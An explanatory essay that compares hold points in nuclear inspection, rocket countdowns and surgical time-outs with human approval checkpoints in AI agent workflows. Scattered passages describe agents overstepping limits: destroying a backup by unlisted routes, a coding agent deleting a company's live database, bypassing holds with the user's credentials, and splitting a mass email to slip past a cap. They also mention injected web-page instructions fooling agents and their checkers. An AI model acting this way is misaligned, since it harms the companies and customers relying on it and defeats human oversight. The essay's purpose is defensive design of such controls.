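# Go/No-Go Hold Points and Abort Authority in AI Agent Workflows

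## Agents, countdowns and the pause before surgery

A hold point is a stage in a process where work must stop until a named authority releases it. Builders of nuclear plants use hold points for inspections, launch teams put them into countdowns, and surgical teams stop at one just before the first incision. Hold points now matter for AI agents too. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions in software, some of which can't be undone. Anyone who deploys an agent therefore has to decide where it must stop until a person says "go", who may halt it, and how to keep a deadline from overriding the halt. Launch and surgical teams have decades of experience with these decisions, including failures.

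### One task from request to result

Suppose an office supply company has 40,000 customer records, many of them duplicates. A sales manager asks an agent to merge the duplicates and write to every customer whose account number changes as a result. The agent's model can only produce text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request for a single software action, such as running a command or sending an email. Other software around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next call.

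*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes the harness as the layer that orders steps, validates outputs and manages failures. The harness is also the natural place for a stop, because a call written by the model cannot change the database unless the harness executes it.

An agent workflow is the chain of steps that one or more agents take to complete a task, including the checks between steps. The workflow for the sales manager's request might run as follows.

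| Step | What the agent does | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the database for records with the same name and address | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Saves a backup copy of the database | Yes, by deleting the copy |
| 3 | Tries the merge on a test copy | Yes, by discarding the test copy |
| 4 | Runs the merge on the live database | Yes, while the backup exists, at a rising cost |
| 5 | Emails 1,200 customers their new account numbers | No |
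| 6 | Deletes the backup to free storage | No |
| 7 | Reports the result to the sales manager | Partly; a correction can follow |

The email is easy to classify because once it has gone out, the company can only send another one. The merge on the live database is harder. A point of no return is the step after which nobody can restore the earlier state without unacceptable losses, and for the merge those losses grow by the hour. Restoring last night's backup erases every order customers have placed since, so reversing the merge at nine in the morning might lose only a few orders, while reversing it at five might lose a great many. Deleting the backup, which looks like routine cleanup, makes the merge permanent. A list of dangerous commands would probably include the mass email but could easily miss the deletion, because whether a step is reversible depends on what else is still in place.

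Some agent tasks already end in a step that needs other people's approval. Zhou and colleagues describe a programming agent that adds a feature to a large body of code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposal that other programmers can accept or refuse. The pull request works as a hold point, but the database task has none unless someone adds one.

### Hold points in quality control

Appendix B to Part 50 of Title 10 of the US Code of Federal Regulations sets out quality assurance requirements for nuclear power plants and fuel reprocessing plants. Its Criterion X, on inspection, does not specify which jobs need mandatory hold points. Where a job does need them, the plant owner's designated representative must witness or inspect the work, and work "shall not proceed without the consent of its designated representative". The job's documents must also show each hold point.

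Under this rule, silence counts as a stop, so welding cannot go ahead while the representative is away. The stopping point is also written down before work begins, so nobody has to argue on the day about whether to check.

Criterion X also requires that the inspectors not be the people who did the work. In the customer database example, the agent that wrote the merge would not be allowed to certify that it is correct. Where nobody can usefully inspect the finished material, the criterion requires monitoring of the methods, equipment and personnel instead. It requires both inspection and monitoring where either alone would give too little control. Criterion XIV of the same appendix, *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*, requires stamps, tags, labels or routing cards that show which inspections an item has passed, so that nobody skips one by accident.

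### The countdown

A countdown is a schedule of preparations that ends in an act nobody can reverse. Launch teams control it with commit criteria, which are conditions written beforehand that the vehicle, the weather and the launch site must meet before the next step may begin. NASA's *Crew Transportation Operations Standards*, which apply to companies that fly astronauts for the agency, define launch commit criteria as "redline limits" for critical launch parameters. Each limit comes with a troubleshooting procedure and decisions that managers have approved in advance. If an engineer sees a pressure reading cross its limit on launch day, the threshold is therefore not open to negotiation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires a launch operator to verify before flight that every commit criterion is satisfied.

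Organisations sometimes go ahead with a criterion unmet. A waiver is a recorded decision to do so. The NASA standards allow for such decisions, since they call for managers to run a process for accepting increased risk when a mission departs from agreed limits.

Launch planners schedule pauses, called built-in holds, so that stopping to check doesn't delay liftoff. NASA's (2026) countdown for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon, uses two clocks for this purpose. The L-minus clock shows the time left until liftoff and runs throughout. The T-minus clock follows the sequence of events and stops during built-in holds. During one hold, which lasts two hours and 45 minutes, the launch team decides whether to start fuelling the rocket.

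Teams make the last decision before a rocket launch through a go/no-go poll, a roll call in which each responsible person says whether their part is ready. On the Space Shuttle, according to NASA's *Countdown 101*, a guide for the public, the launch director and two other authorities polled their teams during the final built-in hold, at T-minus nine minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) required launch operators to poll "by position" the people who oversaw all safety-critical systems. Because the positions are listed in advance, a missing answer shows that one is unfilled.

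Launch teams also distinguish between three ways of stopping. A hold pauses a process that can resume, a cutoff ends the attempt, and an abort brings a process under way to a safe state. Under the Shuttle rules, NASA's *Launch Commit Criteria and Background*, hold requests went to the test director, who managed the countdown clock. Cutoff requests went to the operator of the Ground Launch Sequencer, the computer system that ran the last nine minutes of the count. When someone pressed a hold switch, the count continued to the next of several predefined points and stopped there. In the last 31 seconds the system could no longer hold, and the sequencer treated any hold switch as a cutoff.

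The crew transportation standards use "abort" more narrowly, for the forced early return of a crew whose survival depends on it. They use "backout" for the coordinated end of an activity and a careful return to a known, safe state. Software needs something like a backout far more often than something like a forced early return, and the wider sense of "abort" covers both.

All three kinds of stop have a counterpart in the customer database. A hold keeps the merge waiting until the sales manager has looked at the test copy. A cutoff ends the run, but if it comes halfway through the live records, it leaves some customers under new account numbers and others under old ones. The company then needs an abort, in which someone reverses the finished half or restores the backup, then finds out whether the warehouse has already shipped anything to a wrong address.

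### The surgical time-out

Surgeons occasionally operate on the wrong patient or the wrong side of the body, or carry out the wrong procedure. To prevent these errors, the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, requires a routine called the Universal Protocol. The requirement is two decades old, according to the Joint Commission's *Right Patient, Right Care* (2025). The hospital version has been part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025) since January 2026, and the trade publication OR Manager (2025) reported that the new chapter of goals added no requirements.

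The protocol begins with verification, in which staff use a standard list to check that the procedure, patient and site are correct and that the consent form, test results, images, blood products, implants and special equipment are available. They may repeat the check several times, for example at scheduling, at admission and before the patient enters the procedure room.

The next step is site marking, which is mandatory when the procedure could be done at more than one place on the body and a mistake would harm the patient. The practitioner who is accountable for the procedure and will be present for it normally makes the mark, involving the patient if possible. The mark must stay visible after the team has prepared the skin and draped the patient.

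The time-out is the pause just before incision in which the surgical team confirms the patient, procedure and site. A designated team member starts it, and the participants include the person who will operate, the anaesthesia providers, the operating room technician and the circulating nurse, who works outside the sterile area. If a different person then performs a second procedure on the same patient, the team holds another time-out. The Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2024) for outpatient clinics explain that the team suspends other activity as far as possible and does not start the procedure until it has resolved all questions and concerns. The time-out standard in the 2026 hospital text still requires the team to agree on the three items but omits that explanation.

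The Surgical Safety Checklist of the World Health Organization covers more ground. WHO (2009) put 19 items on a single page, and they fall into three pauses:

- Before anaesthesia, the team confirms the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and the consent. As the WFSA, the world federation of anaesthesiologists' societies, describes this pause, the team also checks that the device measuring blood oxygen works and reviews the risk of heavy bleeding.
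- Before incision comes the time-out. In the account of Zagarese, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *The surgical time-out*, it covers the patient's name, the procedure, the medication and the instruments.
- Before the patient leaves the room, the surgeon, the anaesthesiologist and a nurse confirm the instrument count, the specimen and the patient's condition.

Each pause comes at the last moment when a particular correction is still easy to make. Before anaesthesia, the patient can still answer questions. Before the incision, the team can stop without having cut the patient. Before the patient leaves the room, the team can look for a missing instrument while all the staff and equipment are still there. An agent workflow could also use a check like this last one, after the merge and before the agent deletes the backup.

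Zagarese and colleagues timed the time-outs that 58 cardiac surgery teams at two hospitals took before surgery. The time-outs averaged 61 seconds and ranged from 14 to 127, while the operations averaged 229 minutes. They report that most teams use only the time-out portion of the WHO checklist, and that studies of the checklist's benefits have been mostly favourable, with some mixed results.

### Three questions and four views

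In *The Inside of a Time Out*, Feldman (2008) comments on a case in which the team performed the pause but it still worked badly. A 65-year-old man with a recorded allergy to contrast dye was scheduled for repair of a bulge in the main artery of his abdomen. A physician assistant had written that he should receive hydrocortisone beforehand, but nobody had ordered it. The anaesthesiologist was worried about the allergy and meant to discuss it with the surgeon, but the hospital had recently begun to track and report late starts. Under time pressure, the anaesthesiologist put the patient under, then went to deal with another patient and left a trainee in the room.

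At the time-out, a nurse raised the allergy. Everyone looked at the trainee, who spoke haltingly. The surgeons quickly agreed among themselves to give hydrocortisone and carry on. The patient had no evident reaction and did well. The anaesthesiologist returned and was upset to have missed the discussion.

The case first raises doubts about when to pause. The team paused before the incision but after the anaesthetic, when the patient could no longer describe the allergy. Feldman favours a time-out as close to the incision as possible, because that leaves the least room for an irreversible mistake afterwards, and would add pauses at other critical points. The drawback of a pause before the anaesthetic is that in teaching hospitals the senior surgeon may not have arrived yet.

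Abort authority is the recognised right to halt a process without first getting anyone's consent. The nurse could raise a concern, and did, but it is much less clear whether the nurse or the trainee could have kept the surgeons waiting until the anaesthesiologist returned. Even a person who formally has abort authority may not dare to use it.

The stop also has to be protected from schedule pressure. In Feldman's case, the policy on late starts was already discouraging the pause before anyone had entered the operating room. In the nuclear rules, Criterion I of Appendix B requires people who perform quality assurance to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Nobody in Feldman's case had that kind of support.

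Supporters of four views on where people belong in an agent workflow answer these questions differently. Supporters of fixed holds would set a few hold points in advance, before irreversible steps, and let the agent run freely between them. Supporters of action-by-action approval would put an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed tool call, before every consequential action. Supporters of automated checks would have software, often another AI model, allow or block actions, and would involve people only in exceptional cases. Supporters of live supervision would have a person watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong.

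Much of the disagreement is about the detection rate, the share of dangerous or faulty actions that a reviewer catches. If reviewers catch few bad actions at a prompt, adding more prompts improves safety only slightly. A handful of fixed holds may work better than hundreds of prompts if reviewers catch most bad actions when stops are rare and well prepared.

### Where the comparison is weak

A launch team knows its sequence before it starts. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required a countdown rehearsal once the vehicle was in its final configuration, to show that the planned order of events was correct and that each event had enough time. An agent often has no planned order of events. It chooses each tool call based on the last result, so one failed search can lead it to take a series of steps that nobody has seen before. Zhou and colleagues list this as a recurrent weakness of language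 models that work without outside support, which often work out long procedures afresh instead of executing them consistently.

A hold point "before step 5" is of little use when an agent may never reach step 5, or may reach it twice. The designer has to attach the hold to a kind of action instead, such as any email to more than ten customers, and can't be sure of listing every kind that needs one. Developers can make the steps more predictable by giving the agent written procedures, which Zhou and colleagues call skills. A workflow with this kind of fixed structure is much closer to a countdown than an agent that chooses its own steps.

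Launches are also rare, while a company may run the same agent thousands of times a day. If an agent runs 5,000 times a day and each run has one hold point as short as the cardiac teams' average time-out, people would spend about 85 hours a day on the holds, which is full-time work for ten or eleven reviewers. Surgery is a closer comparison because a busy hospital repeats its pause many times a day. Zagarese and colleagues cite complaints that teams let the pause decay into ticking a box. But a surgical team has the patient in front of them, while the person who releases an agent's hold may have seen none of the earlier steps and may be reading the agent's own summary of its work.

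Other differences favour software. A company can try a merge on a copy of its database and then discard the copy, but a launch team cannot undo a launch. Waiting also usually does less harm. In the Artemis II plan, any problem that stops the count after the automated launch sequencer takes over, about half a minute before liftoff, ends that day's attempt. An agent that waits overnight for an answer mostly just delays the work by a night, unless it has stopped halfway through changing the live records.

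## Fixed holds before steps that cannot be undone

Most of what an agent does is harmless or easy to reverse. In the customer database example, the agent might make several hundred tool calls while it searches, copies and tests, but only the live merge, the mass email and the deletion of the backup can leave the company unable to go back. Supporters of fixed holds would stop the agent before those steps and otherwise leave it alone. An approver who gets so few requests can spend twenty minutes on each. The stop also doesn't depend on anyone noticing that something is wrong, because the agent halts every time. And since everyone knows where the agent will stop, the company can work out beforehand what the approver needs to see.

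### Three holds in the Artemis II countdown

Artemis II lifted off on 1 April 2026 after a countdown of about two days. NASA built three holds into the last 13 hours.

The hold before fuelling lasted two hours and 45 minutes and began after non-essential staff had left the pad. The decision whether to fuel came an hour and 45 minutes into the hold, which gave a team running late that long to catch up. After a "go", the team spent most of the remaining hour chilling pipes and engine systems, and liquid hydrogen began to flow slowly into the rocket five minutes before the hold ended. According to Starlust's *Artemis II launch director gives official 'go'* (2026), launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson polled "go" for fuelling at 7:33 a.m., within about a minute of the planned time.

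The next hold lasted an hour and ten minutes. It began once the tanks were full and the ground equipment was only topping them up, and ended as the astronauts boarded, four hours before liftoff. NASA's timeline lists no poll during this hold, but the pause between fuelling and boarding lets the team see how the full tanks behave before anyone climbs aboard.

The last hold stopped the countdown for 30 minutes with ten minutes remaining. The plan called for the final poll seven minutes before the count resumed.

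According to NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026), engineers were working at 5 p.m. on a communication problem with the flight termination system, which lets people on the ground destroy a rocket that veers off course. The launch was "no-go" without assurance that the system would work. The engineers devised a test of the equipment and had resolved the problem by 5:15. At 6:19 the team extended the last hold to finish its preparations. NASA reported a unanimous "go" at 6:22, and the rocket lifted off at 6:35, eleven minutes after the launch window opened. One successful launch can't show that the holds prevented an accident, but the extra preparation used only eleven minutes of a two-hour window because the team did it while the rocket could still wait.

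Once the count resumes at T-10 minutes, stopping becomes more expensive in steps.

| Where the clock stops | What the team can do | What is happening to the rocket |
|---|---|---|
| At T-6 minutes | Wait for the rest of the launch window, less the six minutes still needed | The core stage's tanks are about to come up to pressure |
| Between T-6 minutes and T-1 minute 30 seconds | Wait up to three minutes and resume; a longer stop sends the count back to T-10 minutes | The auxiliary power units start at T-4 minutes |
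| After T-1 minute 30 seconds, before the automated launch sequencer takes over | Return to T-10 minutes, if enough of the window remains | The core stage is running on its own power |
| After the sequencer takes over, at about T-30 seconds | End the attempt for the day | The main engines start at T-6.36 seconds |

If engineers need five minutes to understand a strange reading at T-6 minutes, the launch slips by five minutes. At T-5 minutes, it slips by at least ten, because the team has to repeat part of the count. In the last half minute, the team has to call off the launch for the day.

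### The Shuttle's seven hold points

NASA's Space Shuttle countdown had seven hold points in its last nine minutes, each named for the step it preceded, such as "Prior to APU start".

| Hold point | Next step | What changes with that step |
|---|---|---|
| T-9 minutes | The Ground Launch Sequencer starts | A computer runs the rest of the count |
| T-7 minutes 30 seconds | The access arm swings back | The crew loses its walkway off the vehicle |
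| T-5 minutes | The auxiliary power units (APUs) start | The units, which drive the hydraulic pumps, begin to burn their fuel |
| T-4 minutes | Purge sequence 4 begins | The main engines get their last flush of gas before ignition |
| T-2 minutes 55 seconds | The liquid oxygen tank comes up to pressure | The tank stops venting |
| T-1 minute 57 seconds | The liquid hydrogen tank comes up to pressure | The tank stops venting |
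| T-31 seconds | The automatic sequence starts | Nobody can hold the count any longer |

These differ from the Shuttle's built-in holds, which also numbered seven. Scientific American's *Why Does the Space Shuttle Launch Countdown Have So Many Stops* lists them at 27, 19, 11, six and three hours and at 20 and nine minutes left on the countdown clock. For the launch it describes, the 43-hour countdown began about 70 hours before liftoff, so planned holds took up about 27 hours. Each hold had its own list of safety checks.

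Only T-9 minutes appears on both lists. On one flight followed by the European Space Agency (ESA), the hold there was scheduled to last 40 minutes, during which managers and engineers answered a series of polls. At the other six points in the table, the count continued unless a person or a computer had signaled a stop. An agent workflow can use both arrangements, with a few places where the agent always waits for a release and many more where it can stop cleanly if someone asks.

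Bob Sieck, a former Shuttle launch director, says in a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare that hold points gave the team a "convenient, graceful" point to stop when anyone reported a problem. The team held there until it had resolved the issue.

### Where to put a hold

Both countdowns follow the same placement rule, which is to stop just before the commitment, while the system can still wait safely.

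Sometimes no single moment satisfies both parts of the rule. Igniting the solid boosters commits a rocket to flight, so the latest possible hold would be one second before ignition. But by then the main engines on Artemis II have been running for more than five seconds, and controllers cannot leave them running while people talk. The hold therefore has to move back to the last point at which the rocket can wait, and computers monitor the limits from there to liftoff. Moving it back much further would be risky because wind, temperature and hardware can all change between approval and ignition.

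Waiting adds risk even at a good hold point. Sieck explains in the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture that the longer the Shuttle sat on the ground with its systems running, the more likely a new fault became. He sometimes had to persuade colleagues to stop hoping for better weather when it was already good enough.

The Shuttle programme applied the same rule weeks before launch by holding a review before moving the vehicle to the pad. It did this because connecting and checking everything at the pad took about a week, and the team had to undo that work if the vehicle went back. Sieck estimated that about one trip to the pad in five still ended in a return for weather or technical reasons.

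An agent can also get into states where waiting causes problems, such as a half-finished merge or a lock on the orders table that keeps anyone else from entering a sale. A designer who applies the rule to an agent has to look for such states and put the hold before them.

### What a commit criterion looks like

At a hold, the team checks the system against its commit criteria. According to Sieck, the Shuttle's three-day launch count had roughly 500 such criteria, which drew on thousands of measurements monitored mostly by computers.

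NASA's *Artemis II Weather Criteria* (2026) set different limits for rollout, fueling and liftoff. The rocket cannot leave its assembly building if the forecast chance of lightning within 20 nautical miles is above 10%, and the team cannot start fueling if the chance within five nautical miles is above 20%. Liftoff has its own rules, including a ban on launching through precipitation.

The Shuttle's hardware criteria are more elaborate. Here are the main parts of one that NASA wrote for the ground equipment:

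| As written | In plain words |
|---|---|
| "Orbiter Aft Compartment Purge Pressure Anomaly" | The pressure of the nitrogen flowing into the Shuttle's tail is wrong |
| "Orb Aft I/F Press Ind": minimum 44, maximum 86 "InH2O" | Pressure where the ground supply meets the vehicle, in inches of water; normally about 69 |
| "Orb Aft Duct Press Ind": minimum 66, maximum 98 "InH2O" | Pressure in the supply duct; normally about 88 |
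| "From Start of ET Cryo Tanking (T-6 hours) to Go for RSLS Start" | The limits apply from the start of fuelling until T-31 seconds |
| "Depleted inert environment could result in potential accumulation of hazardous gases" | Without enough nitrogen, leaking fuel could build up in the tail |

The limits apply only from the start of fuelling because the nitrogen is needed to keep the compartment inert while propellant flows. The entry also gives the basis for the numbers. The minimums, for example, assume worst-case leakage and a required flow of about 75 pounds of nitrogen a minute. So anyone asked to sign a waiver can see what risk they would be accepting.

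The normal values are also useful because a reading can meet the criterion and still be unusual, as a reading of 50 at the vehicle would be. Sieck describes a second group of senior engineers who asked whether each reading was "within family", meaning close to what the same system had shown before. A company that runs similar merges every month could check its agent's merges the same way. If earlier merges combined 2% of the records and this one combines 9%, someone should find out why, even if every test has passed.

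### The customer database with holds in place

The placement rule changes the order of the customer database task. Originally, the agent made its backup first and then tested the merge, so the backup was already ageing when the live merge began. In the version below, the agent makes the backup after the test, just before the live merge, and keeps it for at least two weeks after the emails go out.

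| Step | What the agent does | Hold before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds records with the same name and address | None |
| 2 | Runs the merge on a test copy | None |
| 3 | Makes a fresh backup and restores it on a spare server to prove that it works | None |
| 4 | Merges the live records in batches of 100 | Hold A |
| 5 | Emails 20 customers, then the other 1,180 | Hold B |
| 6 | Reports the result to the sales manager | None |
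| 7 | Deletes the old backup | Hold C |

The criteria and evidence for each hold might look like this. A bank would set tighter limits than an office supply company.

| Hold | Commit criteria | What the approver sees |
|---|---|---|
| A, before the live merge | The number and total value of orders are the same before and after the test merge. Reviewers found no wrong merge in a random sample of 300. A backup less than 30 minutes old has passed a restore test. | The merge script, the totals, the sampled records side by side and the log of the restore test |
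| B, before the emails | The live totals match the test totals. No batch ended in an error. The mailing list contains only customers whose number changed. | The number of recipients, five finished emails, any difference between the test and live results, and the number of orders that a restore would now erase |
| C, before the backup goes | Fourteen days have passed. One round of invoices has gone out without a mismatch. No complaint about a merged account is open. A newer backup has passed a restore test. | The complaints, the invoice results and the monthly cost of keeping the old backup |

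The totals should come straight from the database server, because if the agent has misunderstood the task, its own summary will probably contain the same mistake.

The sample size at hold A follows a statistical rule of thumb. If reviewers check *n* random merges and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 50 clean merges, the rate could still be as high as 6%, which would leave about 70 of the 1,200 affected customers sharing an account with a stranger, assuming one merge per customer. After 300 clean merges, the limit is 1%, or about 12 customers. If that is still too many, the agent can pull out the hardest cases, such as a father and son with the same name and address, for a person to check all of them.

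The three holds differ in how well they tolerate delay. At hold A, the agent has not yet changed the live records, so it can wait overnight, but customers keep ordering and the test results become outdated. The backup must therefore meet its criterion when the merge starts. If the approver takes two hours to respond, the agent makes and tests a new backup before it continues.

Hold B should be short, because each new order makes the backup harder to restore. The company should schedule it as a built-in hold, with the approver at their desk when the merge finishes. The team can't drop this hold, because it is the last chance to reverse the merge before customers hear about it. Sending the first 20 emails separately limits the damage from a mistake that everyone has missed. Hold C can last for months because keeping the backup only takes some storage, so if nobody answers, the backup stays.

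The gaps between batches in step 4 work like the Shuttle's unscheduled hold points. The agent normally continues through them without pausing, but if someone asks it to stop, it finishes the current batch first so that it doesn't leave any customer's records half merged.

### Sorting actions by how reversible they are

Before a company can place holds, it has to classify its agent's actions. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The system asks the user to approve or refuse actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling a page. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, another language model decides whether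 to ask the user. The system also has a fixed hold at the start, when the agent shows its plan and waits for the user to accept it.

Mozannar and colleagues tried the prototype on 12 people, who used it for tasks such as ordering a pizza. Half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Four asked for a third option besides approving or refusing. These hour-long sessions show where users welcome a stop, which may differ from where a stop would prevent harm.

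A label for a whole type of action can't distinguish deleting the last good backup from deleting a spare copy. A developer could mark all deletions as irreversible, but this would cause many needless stops. Letting the model decide case by case works only if it has accurate information about whether another copy exists.

### Making an approval binding

An approval offers little protection if the agent can act without it or change the work after receiving it. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems. It describes an agent that holds the credential for merging code while a person reviews that code on another screen. A log might record that Alice approved, but it wouldn't show which version she saw, and the agent could merge without her approval.

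In their design, the agent never holds that credential. A separate program, the commit adapter, has it and carries out the irreversible action only if four conditions hold:

- The steps that the workflow actually took include the approval that this action requires.
- The approver decided under the version of the rules, and the state of the records, that the system fixed when the transaction began.
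- The item about to take effect is identical to the one approved. The adapter compares hashes, short codes that change if anything in a file changes.
- If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule instead of asking someone, the reuse or the rule has passed its own tests.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. An append-only ledger stores the evidence the approver saw, so an auditor can later reconstruct the decision.

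At hold A, the approved item would be the merge script and the list of records to merge. If the agent fixed a small bug in the script after the approval, the hashes would no longer match and the approver would have to review it again. New orders in the live database would not change the hash of the script, so to catch them the company would have to include the current version of each record in the approved item.

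The evidence so far concerns the design's feasibility. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system's plan checker on made-up workflow plans, and it accepted the sound plans and rejected those with a missing approval, the wrong kind of approval or an unguarded path. They also replayed 271,035 recorded decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance. They did not run the design in a live workflow or compare it with an existing approval system, so nobody yet knows how many bad actions it would stop. Each approval has a single decision-maker, so the design currently has no equivalent of a go/no-go poll.

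### Holds where no test can settle the matter

The sales manager can count orders before and after a merge, but many tasks have no such test. *pAI-Econ-claude* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a workflow in which agents develop economic theory, where a model can be mathematically tidy and still rest on false assumptions about the market.

Fixed holds place human judgement where a late reversal would be most disruptive. In the workflow Zhu and colleagues describe, a researcher reviews the work at six scheduled points, from framing the puzzle to handling counterexamples. They identify one of these as the workflow's only unconditional hard stop on a modelling choice. There the researcher must fix the equilibrium concept, which defines what counts as a stable outcome when people respond to one another's choices. Every later proposition and proof depends on it, so a mistake there spoils them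 all, whereas the researcher can correct an overstated interpretation at any time.

Nine automated checks run between the stages. An unfavourable verdict pauses the work until the researcher sends it back, edits it, ends the run or overrides the verdict with a recorded reason, in effect a waiver. A favourable verdict means only that the check found no fault of the kind it was looking for. The checker is also a language model and can make the same mistakes.

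Zhu and colleagues compared this workflow with an ordinary session without checks on five tasks. Two evaluators, who did not know which method produced each paper, both preferred the staged workflow on the same four tasks and the ordinary session on the fifth. The mean severity of failures fell from 1.58 to 1.16, and mean usefulness rose from 2.60 to 3.10. The staged workflow did best on nutrition labels, where it caught a false assumption of monopoly and a false claim about who gains. On the task where the evaluators preferred the ordinary session, the staged workflow oversimplified an interesting mechanism and left the main formal errors in place.

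Five pairs of papers are a small sample, and the staged workflow adds automated critics and written records as well as human stops. The comparison therefore supports the workflow as a whole but can't show how much the hard stop contributed.

### Singapore's guidance on checkpoints

On 22 January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance for organisations that deploy AI agents (Conventus Law, *Singapore introduces new model AI governance framework for agentic AI*, 2026). The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) wrote the guidance and published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. In October, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was reviewing its frameworks again.

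IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) treats continuous human oversight of every workflow as impractical at scale. It advises organisations to define checkpoints that need human approval, especially before sensitive actions. These include high-stakes actions and irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. Unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database unrelated to its work, can also trigger a checkpoint. Users may add their own limits, such as a maximum purchase size.

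IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and clear, state the risk plainly, and leave out long logs. Letting the approver edit a complex plan may work better than asking for a yes or no, and the organisation can require a written justification for a high-risk action. Where possible, the system should enforce the approval, because an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

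Two company cases in the framework are relevant to the customer database. One is CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which explains complex commands in plain language. For a database backup, it explains that the original will not change and says where the copy will go. An approver who can't read the command can follow the explanation, but it comes from the same system that proposed the command, so it can't replace totals taken from the server.

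Dayos, an automation company, scored every type of internal IT request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings and to live software. A company that followed this approach might let the agent prepare the merge and have a database administrator run it. The case study gives no error rates, so readers can't tell from it whether Dayos put each type of request in the right group.

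### Routes that nobody listed

The main objection to fixed holds is that an agent may do something irreversible by a route nobody listed. Suppose the company puts hold C on the command that deletes the backup. An agent trying to free storage could instead delete the disk that contains the backup. It could also shorten the retention period so the storage service erases the file overnight, or close an account that looks unused. In one real case, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a software company.

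Supporters of fixed holds can answer that although there are many ways to destroy the backup, all of them require one of the few credentials that the storage service accepts. If only a commit adapter has that credential, the agent will reach the hold whichever way it tries. Bindschaedler and colleagues make their guarantee depend on this separation, and they point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run commands with the user's own credentials within reach. In that arrangement, an agent can bypass the hold. A company that wants fixed holds therefore has to begin by listing who and what can delete, pay, publish or send.

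A default refusal covers some of the remaining gaps. IMDA advises organisations to deny an action automatically when no approval policy exists for it or the approvers can't be reached. This will stop some harmless work, particularly in the first weeks, when many actions are new. NASA's weather criteria for Artemis II are more flexible. Forecasters who see a hazard that the written rules don't cover report it to the launch director, who decides whether it would endanger the launch.

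Fixed holds help little when an agent does harm through a channel it may use freely. CodeBuddy lets users permanently approve a pattern of commands. IMDA describes how a later command could match a pattern approved for fetching documentation but also write an unexpected file. Tencent's solution monitors commands and asks again when one looks suspicious, but this requires the judgement that a fixed list was supposed to avoid. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a related failure, the misplaced barrier, in which the written plan looks fully guarded but the software takes a path outside it.

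Such a failure can occur in a task as ordinary as the mass email. If the hold applies to any email to more than ten customers, an agent that gets an error at the eleventh address may send 1,200 separate messages instead. A daily limit on the total would catch that, but not a single message promising a customer a refund the company never meant to offer.

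## Approval of each consequential action

Supporters of action-by-action approval deal with unlisted routes by listing the safe actions instead and requiring the agent to ask a person before doing anything else that could cause harm. In the customer database example, the agent could search records without asking, but it would need approval to change the backup's retention period.

### Why ask every time

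Most companies that sell agents already build in some form of approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 products, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. As of April 2026, 15 of them could pause and ask a user to approve an action.

Wang and colleagues argue that the user is the only reliable source on what the user wants. Suppose an agent proposes to delete every .tmp file in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works. The request may not contain that information, in which case a more capable model would lack it too. They also distrust using a second model to check the first instead of asking the user, because a hidden instruction on a web page that tricks the agent may also trick the checker.

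Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide for developers building agents on its platform, gives more practical reasons. Some regulations require human approval, reviewers catch errors that the AI misses, and "high-stakes operations (payments, deletions, external communications) need oversight".

Another argument for approval is that an agent may be able to do things the company hasn't agreed to, such as emailing 1,200 customers because it has the password to the mail server. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, separates the agent's ability to start an operation from the organisation's authority to allow it. Its examples include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. On this view, even an agent that never made mistakes would need approval to block someone's account, because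 a person has to answer for the decision.

The survey shows that companies find approval practical, but not that it prevents harm. An approval prompt is easy to build, and it shifts some of the blame for a bad action onto the user who clicked "allow".

### From proposal to execution

Suppose the agent in the customer database example is ready to send its emails. An approval would go roughly like this:

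1. The model writes the tool call, and the harness compares it with the approval rules before executing anything. Some agents write a whole program that contains many tool calls. For these, *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that scans the finished code for sensitive calls.
2. The harness saves the call. In the design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the saved copy includes the tool's name, its parameters, the records it refers to and a risk assessment.
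3. The harness suspends that part of the run and sends the request to an approver. On Cloudflare's platform, the wait can last for months without keeping the agent running. *Agent-First Tool API* lets the agent do other work in the meantime.
4. The approver allows the call, refuses it or, in systems such as the one in *SemaClaw* (2026), changes it first. The sales manager might remove 30 customers who are in the middle of a complaint.
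5. The harness loads the saved call and executes it. If the approver refused, the agent receives the refusal, ideally with a reason, and can plan something else.

Like the hashes in *Guarded Commits*, the saved copy ensures that the call the approver saw is the one that runs. Cloudflare's software prevents a related problem, repeated calls, in agents that write programs. After an approval, it runs the program again from the start but takes the results of completed calls from a log. As with the merge, the customer records can still change while the request waits for approval.

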